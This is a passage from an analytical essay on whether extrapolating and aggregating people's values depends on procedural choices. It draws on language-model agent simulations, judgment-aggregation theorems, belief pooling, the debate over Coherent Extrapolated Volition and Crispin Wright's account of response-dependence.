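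In debates where the two sides had disagreed when answering alone and one side's answer won, the stronger model prevailed 79.8 percent of the time if it spoke first and 58.8 percent if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8 percent when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4 percent when it spoke last. So exchanging reasons did not remove the order effect, even on questions with correct answers that the debaters could converge on. Questions about values may not have such answers. More rounds might not have reduced the order effect, because agreement had largely leveled off by the fourth round.

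When the stronger model spoke last, it prevailed about 10 percentage points more often if the researchers had told it to be less agreeable. A designer who chooses how stubborn to make simulated people therefore also affects how much the order matters. These results come from models, but Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the first speaker often has an outsized influence on human teams too.

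### Reflecting together or in turn

In the opening example, Ann and Bob agreed if they took turns but kept swapping views forever if they reflected at the same time. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), found a similar difference in a much larger simulation. They reran a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player then copies the highest scorer nearby. Nowak and May had found that cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely, and others took this as evidence that living in fixed places favors cooperation.

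Huberman and Glance put one defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. When all the players updated at once, many cooperators remained after 217 generations. When the players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about 100 generations. Cooperation returned if players updating one at a time acted on out-of-date scores, and longer delays led to more cooperation.

Huberman and Glance argued that real societies rarely have anything that makes everyone act at once, so results that depend on simultaneous updating may have little bearing on them. This is a good reason to exclude simultaneous updating from an extrapolation where it changes the result. Excluding it would prevent the endless swapping between Ann and Bob but still leave open which of them should go first.

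Sometimes a schedule represents something real. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* uses simultaneous updating for populations whose generations do not overlap, and random order for those whose generations do. A secret ballot is also like simultaneous updating, because voters cannot react to one another's votes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of changing opinions, describes intermediate schedules that update a random fraction of the population at each step, between the extremes of one person at a time and everyone at once. It also notes that the two extremes can lead to different outcomes in the same model.

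But the timing of updates does not always change the result. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities of language-model agents, most with 32 members. Each agent had its own expertise or personal profile, sent messages with a reason for its opinion, and could change its mind over eight rounds. The agents normally updated at the same time, which can create artificial back-and-forth switching. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) notes that staggering the updates helps suppress this switching. El and colleagues tried staggered updates too and got similar results.

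Chance affected the result even with a fixed schedule. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same agents, question and connections, so that only the randomness in the models' responses differed. The same community often ended differently, for example still divided in one run but with a clear majority in another. The pattern of connections could also affect the result. On one question, a community kept its initial majority in all four runs with one network and switched sides in all four with another, though this was uncommon.

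### Conventions among language-model agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied conventions in populations of agents, usually 24, that all ran on the same language model. As in the human experiments on naming a face, randomly paired agents each chose a name, here a letter of the alphabet, and scored points if their choices matched. The agents remembered their last few interactions, but the researchers didn't tell them that they belonged to a population. Every population settled on a shared name, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

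When two agents chose different names, each usually switched to the other's, much like Ann and Bob. With the model Llama 3.1, when an agent that had chosen Q met one that had chosen M, the first switched to M 95.1 percent of the time and the second switched to Q 99.5 percent of the time. If the same two agents met again immediately, there would be about a 95 percent chance that both had switched and failed to match again.

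Their memories could then break the cycle. After two such failures, the agent that started with Q would choose M 54.9 percent of the time, and the agent that started with M would choose it 84.8 percent of the time. So they would have a 47 percent chance of matching on M and a 7 percent chance of matching on Q. Agents with no memories chose the two letters about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the preference for M a collective bias because it appears only once agents interact.

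A collective bias can make the result of an extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Nearly every run might end with M because of how the model responds to remembered failures, even though the agents show no preference when questioned separately. A designer might then wrongly conclude that the agents want M. If language models stood in for people, this kind of agreement across runs could be an artifact of the model.

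The choice of model also affects how hard it is to overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the rival name. The share of the population they needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the name. With Llama 3.1, populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) later found similar variety. Conventions tipped at 20 percent in two models and needed 30 percent or more in five. In two others, no committed group tested could overturn them, and in another two, no convention formed. So two simulations of the same town could show different amounts of hysteresis just because they use different models.

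Even within one model, memory and connections can change the result. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 simulations of 16 agents, each of which could interact with only three others. They varied the network and let the agents remember their last two, five or ten interactions. More conventions survived when agents remembered more or when the network consisted of tight local clusters. With a memory of ten, clustered networks settled in about 190 rounds, compared with 615 for less clustered ones, but ended up more fragmented. A designer who stopped once opinions were stable could therefore find one shared convention or several, depending on how much the simulated people remembered and whom they could meet.

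How the situation is described can also matter. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) compared populations that had the same starting conditions and update rules but were given different descriptions of their shared state. The description affected whether the agents synchronized, so two designers could agree on the schedule and still get different results because they worded the prompts differently.

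It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that people and language models can each form conventions among themselves but not with each other, which suggests that they do it differently. Arbitrary names are also a poor substitute for values, because nobody cares which letter the group adopts.

El and colleagues studied something closer to values by asking agents about political issues, such as whether the government should forgive student debt. The agents' profiles drew on data about real people. With three of the four models, discussion moved communities to the right. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75 to 96 percent with Gemma, from 52 to 67 percent with Qwen and from 30 to 37 percent with GPT-4o-mini, while it stayed near 53 percent with Llama. The starting shares and the size of the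 shift varied so much between models that they are weak evidence of what the real people would conclude if they talked to one another.

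## Whether to extrapolate before or after combining people's values

In El and colleagues' political simulations, some communities had a different majority after discussion than before, so the result could depend on when a designer counted the votes. The designer of any procedure that develops and combines people's views faces the same choice.

An extrapolate-first procedure works out what each person would value after reflecting, then combines the results. An aggregate-first procedure combines people's present values into one collective view, then works out what a single mind holding that view would conclude. In a mixed procedure such as CEV, people influence one another while they reflect, so some of the combining happens during extrapolation. If extrapolation and aggregation commuted, the first two procedures would always give the same result.

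### Voting before or after reasoning

Even one of the simplest kinds of reflection, drawing a conclusion from things you already accept, is enough to make the order matter. Suppose a town is considering a ban on a traditional practice. Everyone agrees that a ban is right if and only if the practice is harmful and preventing the harm matters more than keeping the tradition.

| | Is the practice harmful? | Does preventing such harm matter more than the tradition? | Should the town ban it? |
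|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If each person reasons first and they then vote on the ban, the ban loses 2–1. If they vote on the two premises instead, both pass 2–1, and anyone who reasons from those results must conclude that the town should ban the practice. The only difference is whether the reasoning comes before or after the vote, since nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

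*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If two of three judges accept each point but only one accepts both, the defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability and loses if they vote on each point separately.

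A group that follows the majority on every question can therefore contradict itself, like the government that wanted more spending on everything and no tax rise. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) describe a general theorem behind the paradox, that no procedure meeting certain minimal conditions produces consistent collective judgments in every case. To stay consistent, the group has to overrule the majority on at least one question. It could overrule the majority against the ban, or keep that verdict and reject one of the premises. So a designer who chooses to aggregate first still has to decide which majorities to overrule.

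The gap between the two votes can grow with the number of premises. Suppose that 90 percent of a large population accepts each of ten premises, and that accepting one makes a person no more or less likely to accept another. Only about 35 percent of people accept all ten. A conclusion that needs all ten premises therefore loses if people draw their own conclusions before voting, even though each premise would win a vote. People who accept one premise often accept related ones, which would narrow the gap.

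An aggregate-first procedure can even overturn a unanimous verdict. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts that the guard would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss of pay. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but two of the three accept each condition. If the group voted on the conditions, it would have to make a sacrifice that none of its members wants.

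This is a weaker reason to extrapolate first than it looks, because each worker has a different reason for agreeing, which the other two reject. If the danger is serious and the guard works, two of the workers would support the sacrifice once they learned this, and a procedure that extrapolates first would recommend it too. More generally, if everyone comes to accept all the premises but one, each person's conclusion matches their view of the remaining premise, so the two votes agree. Better information can therefore remove the dilemma when most of the disputed premises are factual, but not when two or more are questions of value that people still answer differently after reflecting.

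Discussion doesn't avoid the choice either. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara talk, and whoever is outvoted on a point gives way. If they discuss the premises, Cara comes to accept that the practice is harmful, Bob comes to accept that preventing harm matters more, and all three support the ban. If they discuss the ban itself, Ann gives way and all three oppose it. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, argues that anyone evaluating a way of aggregating views should consider the effects of public deliberation. Here, the choice of voting rule would seem not to matter after deliberation, because everyone ends up agreeing, but what they agree on depends on whether they discussed the premises or the ban. A mixed procedure such as CEV could find complete coherence either way.

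### Averaging beliefs before or after learning

We can compare the two orders exactly for beliefs about facts. Suppose Ann gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and Bob gives it 0.1. They then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by nine. Ann's odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9, and Bob's go from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5.

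If they average their probabilities after seeing the evidence, they get 0.70. If they average them beforehand, they get 0.30, which the evidence then raises to 0.79 (the odds go from 3:7 to 27:7).

The results differ because updating the average gives more weight to whoever thought the evidence was more likely. Suppose the evidence had a 90 percent chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and a 10 percent chance if it was false. Ann would have given the evidence a 50 percent chance, and Bob 18 percent. Updating their average in effect counts Ann's final view almost three times as heavily as Bob's, while averaging after each has updated counts the two equally.

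Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that a difference of this kind can be reasonable. One expert thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while another is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so the first becomes certain that it is mild and the second remains certain that it is severe. Someone who averages these updated forecasts equally would give each possibility 50 percent. Someone who averaged the original forecasts equally and then learned of the outbreak would give a mild outbreak 9 percent and a severe one 91 percent, because the first expert had thought any outbreak unlikely. The updated forecasts no longer show which expert predicted better.

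Yang would therefore require the two orders to agree only when the experts agreed on the probability of each possibility that the evidence rules out. The evidence then gives no reason to think one expert is a better forecaster than another, and simple averaging gives the same result in either order.

This gives a designer one reason to keep a record of people's original opinions as well as their extrapolated ones. But the reason applies to forecasts, and it is less clear what would count as a good track record for values.

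Another method, geometric pooling, gives 0.75 in either order. With two people who count equally and a single yes-or-no hypothesis, the rule is

pooled odds = √(Ann's odds × Bob's odds).

Combining the odds before the evidence gives √(1 × 1/9) = 1/3, which the evidence then multiplies by 9 to give 3. Combining them after the evidence also gives √(9 × 1) = 3. The order makes no difference because √(9a × 9b) = 9√(ab) for any odds a and b. With more than two possibilities, the rule multiplies the two people's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

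In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) proves that when there are at least three possibilities, only geometric rules, which may weight people unequally, meet three conditions. Combining people's beliefs before or after they all learn the same evidence must give the same result, the group must adopt any complete set of beliefs that all its members share, and small changes in people's beliefs must not make the result jump.

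A drawback of geometric pooling is that the result depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. Suppose Ann and Bob both give a hypothesis 20 percent. If the only alternative is that it is false, geometric pooling also gives it 20 percent. But if the designer splits the alternative in two, and Ann gives the parts 79 percent and 1 percent while Bob gives them 1 percent and 79 percent, geometric pooling gives the hypothesis 53 percent. The group would then accept an even bet on it that both Ann and Bob would refuse. Ordinary averaging gives 20 percent however the designer divides the alternative. Dietrich counts this as the main argument for averaging, but notes that in practice people may revise their own probabilities when they start to consider finer possibilities.

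Geometric pooling also lets anyone veto a possibility. If Bob gives it zero probability, the group must do the same, however likely Ann thinks it is. In Yang's example, every possibility has zero probability according to at least one expert, so geometric pooling gives no answer. If people from one of Kuran's silenced societies took part, then before anyone heard the evidence, the group could rule out the beliefs that nobody there had dared to voice.

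No standard rule avoids every order effect, so a designer may have to accept one to avoid another. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, study what happens when you consult people in turn and adjust your other opinions after each conversation. Among the standard rules, only multiplying people's odds without taking the root makes the order of the conversations irrelevant. But when Ann and Bob see the same evidence, this rule gives 0.5 if they combine their views first and 0.9 if they combine them afterward, because combining afterward counts the evidence twice.

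### When learning reverses a group's decision

The order can also change what a group decides. In an example that Dietrich adapts from earlier work, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Both value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0. The first values losing at −5, while the second, who cares only for honor, values it at 0. Each thinks he has an 85 percent chance of winning, so both want to fight.

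Averaging their values gives the group 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance, so for the group the duel is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.75,

and it prefers not to fight.

Both men then learn that the second does not have a superior weapon, which he had thought 70 percent likely and the first only 10 percent. If each man updates his beliefs before the group averages them, the duel is worth −0.19 and the group still opposes it. If the group instead averages their beliefs first and then updates the average, the duel is worth 0.08 and the group now favors it. Pooling their beliefs geometrically gives about 0.01 in either order, so under that rule the group comes to narrowly favor the duel.

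### Combining beliefs and values separately

Before the news about the weapon, the group opposed a duel that both its members wanted. This is hard to avoid. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that choose the option with the highest expected value, and imposed the following conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
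- If all the members hold the same beliefs, the group holds them too.
- The group never chooses an option if another would be better for some members, by their own lights, and worse for none.

They proved that only a dictatorship over beliefs can meet these conditions, meaning the group must always adopt one particular member's beliefs. The duel shows where the difficulty comes from. Each man wants to fight because he expects to win, but they can't both be right. A group with a single set of beliefs can see this, so it may reject something that all its members prefer.

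One response is that the group should sometimes do so. Dietrich follows the economist Philippe Mongin in calling an agreement spurious when it rests on conflicting beliefs. For example, all the citizens of a state might want to leave a union, some because they think independence would open the state to the world and others because they think it would close it off. At least one side will be disappointed. Dietrich's theorem therefore requires a group to respect agreement only when its members share all their beliefs. Given this requirement, the group has to combine its members' values by a weighted sum and their beliefs by geometric pooling.

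Another response is to extrapolate first. If people learned the same facts until their beliefs matched, their agreements would no longer be spurious, and a weighted sum of their values could respect all those agreements. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives conditions under which beliefs converge this way, but no limit on how long this takes.

Bringing people's beliefs close together may not be enough. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) extends the impossibility to people who consider many probability distributions possible and some more plausible than others. Even if the group can leave options unranked, a planner who respects every unanimous preference has to ignore somebody completely unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible. The result still applies if the distribution one person considers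 most plausible differs only slightly from everyone else's. A designer who extrapolates first therefore needs beliefs to match exactly, or has to overrule some unanimous preferences that rest on the remaining differences.

### When reflection changes values

None of these results shows how to combine values that change during extrapolation. In Dietrich's theorem, learning changes people's beliefs but not their basic values. If Fred became less hateful or more patient during an extrapolation, geometric pooling would not guarantee the same result in either order. Bayes' rule is a widely accepted way to revise beliefs, but there is no comparable rule for revising basic values.

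The earlier model, in which each person's view is a number from 0 to 100, shows what the result would depend on. Suppose that each round of reflection halves everyone's distance to 60. If Ann starts at 0 and Bob at 100, one round takes them to 30 and 80, and the average is 55. If they average their views first, they get 50, and one round takes that to 55. The results match because reflection has the form

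new view = a + b × old view,

with the same a and b for everyone.

Extrapolating people's values before combining them can give a different result from combining them first when reflection has more than one attractor. Suppose reflection moves views below 50 toward 20 and views above 50 toward 80. Ann and Bob start at 45 and Cara at 70. If each reflects alone for long enough, they end near 20, 20 and 80, with an average of about 40. But their starting views average 53.3, and a single mind that began there would end near 80. Combining first would then take the group to a view that Ann and Bob would move away from if they reflected alone.

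It is even less clear what to do when people reflect in different ways. Suppose that reflection draws Ann toward 30 and Bob toward 75. If they reflect first, they end at 30 and 75, which average 52.5. If the designer combines their views first, he or she has to decide where reflection would draw the average view. How someone reflects depends on their temperament, which arguments they find convincing and what they can't bring themselves to accept. A collective verdict has none of these, so the designer has to supply them or find a way to combine people's habits of reflection as well as their views. Any effect of that decision on the result would be an artifact.

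### The dispute over CEV

Stuart Armstrong argued in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that coherence and extrapolation, the two parts of Yudkowsky's proposal, conflict with each other. He gave the example of a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies are a very poor guide to whether they are polite or kind in everyday life. They are a better guide to how these people vote and which charities they support, and the best guide to how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power, where one person's ideal world could be terrible for the others.

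Armstrong thought that people's visions of an ideal world stay pure because nobody has to live in them with anyone else. Extrapolation would draw on these visions, especially when it asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. He concluded that the more we extrapolate, the harder it becomes to find coherence. Supposing that people had grown up farther together is meant to reconcile their visions, but he thought this only hides the difficulty.

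Armstrong therefore thought it would be better to construct humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolate it, starting from the everyday agreement he had described. But an exchange in the comments on his post pointed to a weakness. Social life quickly makes people behave alike because others can enforce behavior, but values converge much more slowly, if at all. The Marxist and the libertarian may both be polite to their neighbors to avoid the consequences of rudeness, so a procedure that combines values first could wrongly count their politeness as a shared value.

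The common ground may also contain too few values to extrapolate safely. Yudkowsky made the related point that an AI programmed with ten moral principles would act without regard for any of the hundreds of human drives those principles left out. A mind made only of what everyone already agrees on would lack many of the values that guide and restrain a real person's thinking, so it might reach conclusions that no real person would.

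Someone else replied that extrapolation should come first because people can agree without becoming alike. They can compromise on a joint plan instead of trying to defeat one another, and history suggests that cooperation is increasing. If this continues, extrapolated people will find agreement more easily than present ones. People in the discussion disagreed about how strongly this trend supports extrapolating first, since CEV is an algorithm and needn't continue any historical trend. A compromise also depends on what happens if talks fail, as the flaw in Bostrom's parliament showed, so the designer's choice of fallback would affect what people agreed to.

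In his reply, Yudkowsky questioned how Armstrong pictured extrapolation. He said the machine should model what a fundamentalist would choose if they expected the same concrete consequences that the machine expects, rather than tell a simulated fundamentalist that God does not exist and record the angry response. He thought this would mostly remove grand visions from the calculation, except where they applied to situations that people would actually live in. When asked whether this had always been the plan, he said he had not spelled it out at the time and was still unsure how to balance what people say they want against their urges.

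This reply reduces Armstrong's problem but does not solve it. It would filter out ideals that people would abandon once they saw what living under them was like. If the Marxist and the libertarian each still preferred their own society after seeing both in detail, the disagreement would remain.

In the original essay, Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect coherence despite deep conflicts. Two peoples who hate each other wish for opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, but the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who wanted everyone to do well, add up. But this argument is about combining wishes, and present wishes would cancel and add up in the same way. It favors extrapolating first only if reflection gives people more goodwill, in which case it depends on the prediction that Armstrong doubted.

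Another commenter suggested that an AI do for each group only what the group's present and extrapolated values both support. This would protect people from conclusions they can't yet recognize as their own, but it would also prevent the AI from acting on anything they might learn that conflicts with their present prejudices.

### Separate wishes or a shared decision

One could avoid aggregation by giving each person or community what they would want after extrapolation. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a separate CEV for every community. Yudkowsky had considered the individual version in 2004 and rejected it as a starting point, but not as a possible final arrangement.

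His main argument was that people can move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back, which he called a "one-way hatch". If everyone's extrapolated wishes are combined into one decision, that decision could be to let individuals go their own way. If the machine instead serves each person separately, nobody has the power to change the rules about how the separate wishes interact, and any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He said that if the hatch opened only in the other direction, he would start with individuals.

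An individual procedure also has to specify who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human. Its genes and parents guide it toward adulthood, so a machine that extrapolated only what was in the baby's mind might turn the baby into something very strange. With a collective procedure, adults' wishes for children could count too, and people could decide later whether to give chimpanzees a say.

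This argument rules out only ending with separate results. Extrapolating people separately and then combining the results would still produce one decision, which could rewrite the rules. Yudkowsky's objection to that design was the earlier one about reflecting alone in a padded cell.

The hatch may also be harder to open than Yudkowsky hoped. He accepted that if 80 percent of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to exclude the other 20 percent, who would then have no way to leave. Arbital's later account suggests a check in which the machine would also extrapolate its builders as a group, which could only approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If the group rejected it, the machine would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the group rejected that result too, the machine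 would shut down. The check could prevent a disaster, but it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has.

### Goertzel's alternative

In his 2010 blog post *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed dropping most of the extrapolation, objecting that it can override choices people regard as their own. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill a man but would give up that wish if he outgrew his hatred. Goertzel rewrote the story so that Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother. If Fred outgrew such feelings, the marriage might disgust him, but few people would want a machine to conclude that he does not really want to marry her.

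Goertzel's method searches for one set of goals and beliefs that scores well on four measures: logical consistency, compactness, evidence for its beliefs, and average similarity to the sets that people actually hold. He combined goals and beliefs together because a goal's meaning often depends on the person's beliefs. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem assumes that goals and beliefs are aggregated separately, so it doesn't apply directly to his method. But Nakamura's result doesn't depend on that assumption, so a group that chose by expected value would still have to overrule some unanimous preferences or ignore someone.

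A search of this kind handles the discursive dilemma differently from a vote on the premises. Suppose we consider only consistent views and measure how close each one is by counting its differences from people's answers. In the pay example, accepting the sacrifice and all three conditions differs from the workers' answers in six places, while each worker's own view differs from the others' answers in only four. The workers' own views are therefore the closest, and all three reject the sacrifice, so the result matches their unanimous verdict. In the town, Ann's, Bob's and Cara's views tie at four differences each, so the choice about the ban must then depend on something else, such as the evidence about harm.

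The method also leaves many settings open, including how to measure similarity, simplicity and evidence, and how to weigh them against one another. For example, if three people's views are 0, 10 and 80, the view with the smallest average distance from theirs is 10, the one with the smallest average squared distance is 30, and the one with the smallest maximum distance is 40. Goertzel considered this freedom an advantage. He expected the method to produce a family of acceptable goal systems and expected people to argue about the settings. He suspected that CEV would have as many open settings if written out in the same detail, so that one weight might decide whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

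According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel revised the proposal in 2012 because readers had taken aggregation to mean averaging. The revised version would blend people's values and perspectives into a new whole, as people do when they combine ideas creatively. Blending avoids some crude compromises, but it adds another source of variation because two people can blend the same ideas differently.

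Goertzel had a further reason for comparing whole sets of beliefs at once. In experiments with a reasoning system called PLN, he found that repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time sometimes led very far from the original beliefs, even when there was a consistent set close by. He thought extrapolation could move too far from people's present values in the same way. But staying close to those values is only an advantage if they are good enough. If the method had been applied in 1800, it might have produced a more consistent version of a morality that accepted slavery.

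His answer was that the method would evolve along with humanity, so people would outgrow their errors themselves instead of having a machine do it for them. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* also suggests counting only the views people hold in a reflective state of mind, and teaching them to reflect more before combining their views. Each time the machine repeated the calculation, it would combine the values people had by then. Moral growth would therefore still come before aggregation, but in real life, along a single path that the machine's earlier decisions had helped shape.

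## When a result that varies is still a fact about people

Every way of extrapolating and combining people's values gives answers that depend partly on the designer's choices, but those answers can still be facts about the people. A runner might cover 400 meters in 60 seconds on a track and 80 seconds on sand, and both times are facts about her. It would be a mistake to report either as her 400-meter time without mentioning the surface.

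### Conditional and unconditional claims

Suppose an accurate simulation shows that the people of a town would endorse a ban on factory farming if they went through procedure P from starting state S. This is a fact about them, since other people might reject the ban after the same procedure, but it is conditional on P and S. If the same people would reject the ban after another procedure, Q, that is a second conditional fact, and both can be true.

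The unconditional claim is that a ban is what these people would value, and the result from Q does count against it. To get from the conditional claim to the unconditional one, the designer has to show either that every admissible procedure leads to the ban, which would put the ban in the robust core, or that there is a good reason to prefer P. If the runner's next race is on a beach, her time on sand is the one that matters. The designer needs a comparable reason for choosing P, and it can't be that P leads to the ban.

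Conditional facts about people are easy to find. If thorough enough brainwashing would make people want to become paperclips, that is a fact about them too, so showing that an output is about people doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it. Conditional facts can still be useful. If the townspeople learned that they would support the ban after hearing the farmers first and oppose it after hearing them last, they could arrange a debate in which each side spoke twice. A machine that had to act on a single answer would need more than these conditional facts, because they give a different answer for each order.

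### Tracking a truth or settling it

The meaning of a varying result depends on whether people's judgments track a truth or settle it, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Crispin Wright. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* introduces the distinction through a dialogue by Plato, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them.

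Wright treats shape as Socrates treats piety. A table is square or not whatever anyone thinks, and measuring it can show that it isn't the shape it looks. He treats color as Euthyphro treats piety. If people with normal eyesight look carefully in good light and judge something red, their judgment makes it true that it is red. People can still be wrong about color, for example when the light is bad.

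Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares tracking the truth to photography. If two photographs show the same scene in incompatible ways, one of the cameras was faulty or misused. So if moral judgments track a truth, and two courses of reflection end in opposite verdicts on factory farming, at least one of them went wrong, even if nobody can find the mistake. The variation would then be a sign of an unreliable procedure. Wright doubts that morality works this way, because people seem able to disagree about mercy killing, individual freedom or the moral status of animals without anyone reasoning badly.

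Wright also expects that a fact people track will explain more than their beliefs about it. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. He thinks moral facts explain nothing of this kind unless someone has first recognized them. A designer could use this test. If Fred already values loyalty more than fairness, this should show up in whom he forgives and what he regrets. If the only sign of this preference is the procedure's output, the procedure may well have created it.

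If judgments settle the truth, opposite verdicts need not involve a mistake, but it doesn't follow that both are true. Wright suggests that a moral claim could count as true if it is "superassertible", meaning that people can justify it on some body of information and it stays justified however much that information grows or improves. He doesn't discuss order, but suppose Maya justifiably condemns factory farming after hearing ten arguments, and would justifiably have accepted it after hearing them in reverse. Neither verdict is justified under every way of acquiring the information, so on a natural reading of Wright's definition, neither is true. Wright similarly says that when people could never resolve a disagreement about whether something is funny, we hesitate to call either opinion true.

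A designer who thinks reflection settles what people value still has to specify under what conditions it does. For color, Wright uses statistically normal conditions, such as outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day. He requires that the conditions not amount to "whatever it takes to get the right answer" and not presuppose any facts about the object's color. This gives him a principled reason to prefer some conditions to others. Extrapolation has no normal conditions, because nobody has undergone it.

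The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *anti realist views of objectivity* notes that someone could treat right and wrong like color. Wright argues that this fails because judging whether a remark was culpably insensitive requires suitable moral principles, and which principles are suitable is itself a moral question. The conditions for judging well therefore presuppose answers to the kind of question they were meant to settle. A designer could avoid this by extrapolating people as they are, without requiring them to be kind or unbiased, but would lose much of the improvement on present wishes that idealization was supposed to provide.

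The conditions needed to judge a color can change it. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its color properly, you have to turn on the light, and then it turns green. Wright's solution is to make the whole claim conditional: if the light is good, the chameleon is green if and only if people judge it to be green. This leaves open what color it is in the dark. Reflection may likewise change the values it is meant to reveal. If it does, a designer can conclude only that what people endorse after reflecting is what they value then, not that they value it now.

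*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of course notes, describes a further objection by the philosopher Mark Johnston. We can explain why someone believes a thing is red by saying that it is red, but this explanation no longer seems to work if being red consists in what people would judge under good conditions. Similarly, if people's values are whatever they endorse after reflection, a designer can't explain why they endorsed something by saying that they valued it. But the designer can explain the endorsement by what the people were like before they reflected, and can test that explanation by running the same procedure on different people.

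### Two towns and two procedures

Suppose a designer extrapolates the values of people in two towns, Ashford and Brookfield, using two procedures. In P, everyone reads the evidence about factory farming before discussing it, while in Q they discuss it first. The designer runs each procedure many times for each town, so that chance differences between runs average out, and records average support for a ban on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows five possible sets of results.

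| What the results depend on | Ashford, P | Ashford, Q | Brookfield, P | Brookfield, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town only | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| The procedure only | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Both, separately | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Both, in combination | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Neither | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The difference between 70 and 30 is a fact about people if only the town matters, and an artifact if only the procedure matters. In the second case, anyone who ran P in Ashford and Q in Brookfield would report that Ashford cared more about animals, even though the towns do not differ.

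When both matter separately, each result is a sum:

support = 50 ± 20 for the town ± 10 for the procedure.

For example, Ashford under P gets 50 + 20 + 10 = 80. The procedure affects how much support the designer reports, but Ashford comes out 40 points ahead of Brookfield either way. Ashford's lead is therefore a fact about the people in the two towns, even though the exact levels are not.

When the effect of the procedure depends on the town, even the comparison between towns depends on the procedure. Ashford supports the ban after reading first and opposes it after talking first, while Brookfield does the reverse. Each town averages 50 across the two procedures, and each procedure averages 50 across the two towns, so a designer who looked only at these averages would see no differences. The conditional claims are facts about the two towns, but we can't conclude from them whether either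 town simply supports the ban.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. The two towns may share a value that any reasonable procedure would find, or both procedures may produce 70 for everyone, as procedures built on Smith's later standard for ideal agents might. We can check by inventing a third population with extremely different views and extrapolating it too. If it also gets 70, the agreement between the real towns is weaker evidence about them, and if Yudkowsky's potted plant gets 70, the procedure isn't measuring anyone's values.

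Agreement between P and Q is also weak evidence if they share a flaw, such as the biases of a language model that both use to simulate people.

It can also be unclear whether a difference belongs to the people or to the procedure. East and West Germans gave different answers partly because they had lived under different governments. Their histories are part of who they are, so the difference counts as a fact about them. But suppose a designer extrapolates Iranians' values from public opinion in 1977 and again from 1979. Any difference between the results comes from the procedure because the designer chose the dates, even though Iranians really held both sets of opinions. The test gives a clear answer only after someone decides which of people's circumstances count as part of who they are.

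Statisticians have a similar method for checking how much their own choices matter. Before analyzing a survey, a researcher must decide which answers to exclude and how to group the rest, and several options may be defensible. In 2016 Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Five choices with three options each give 243 analyses. If nearly all of them agree, the finding doesn't depend much on the researcher's choices. If they disagree, readers can see which choices are responsible.

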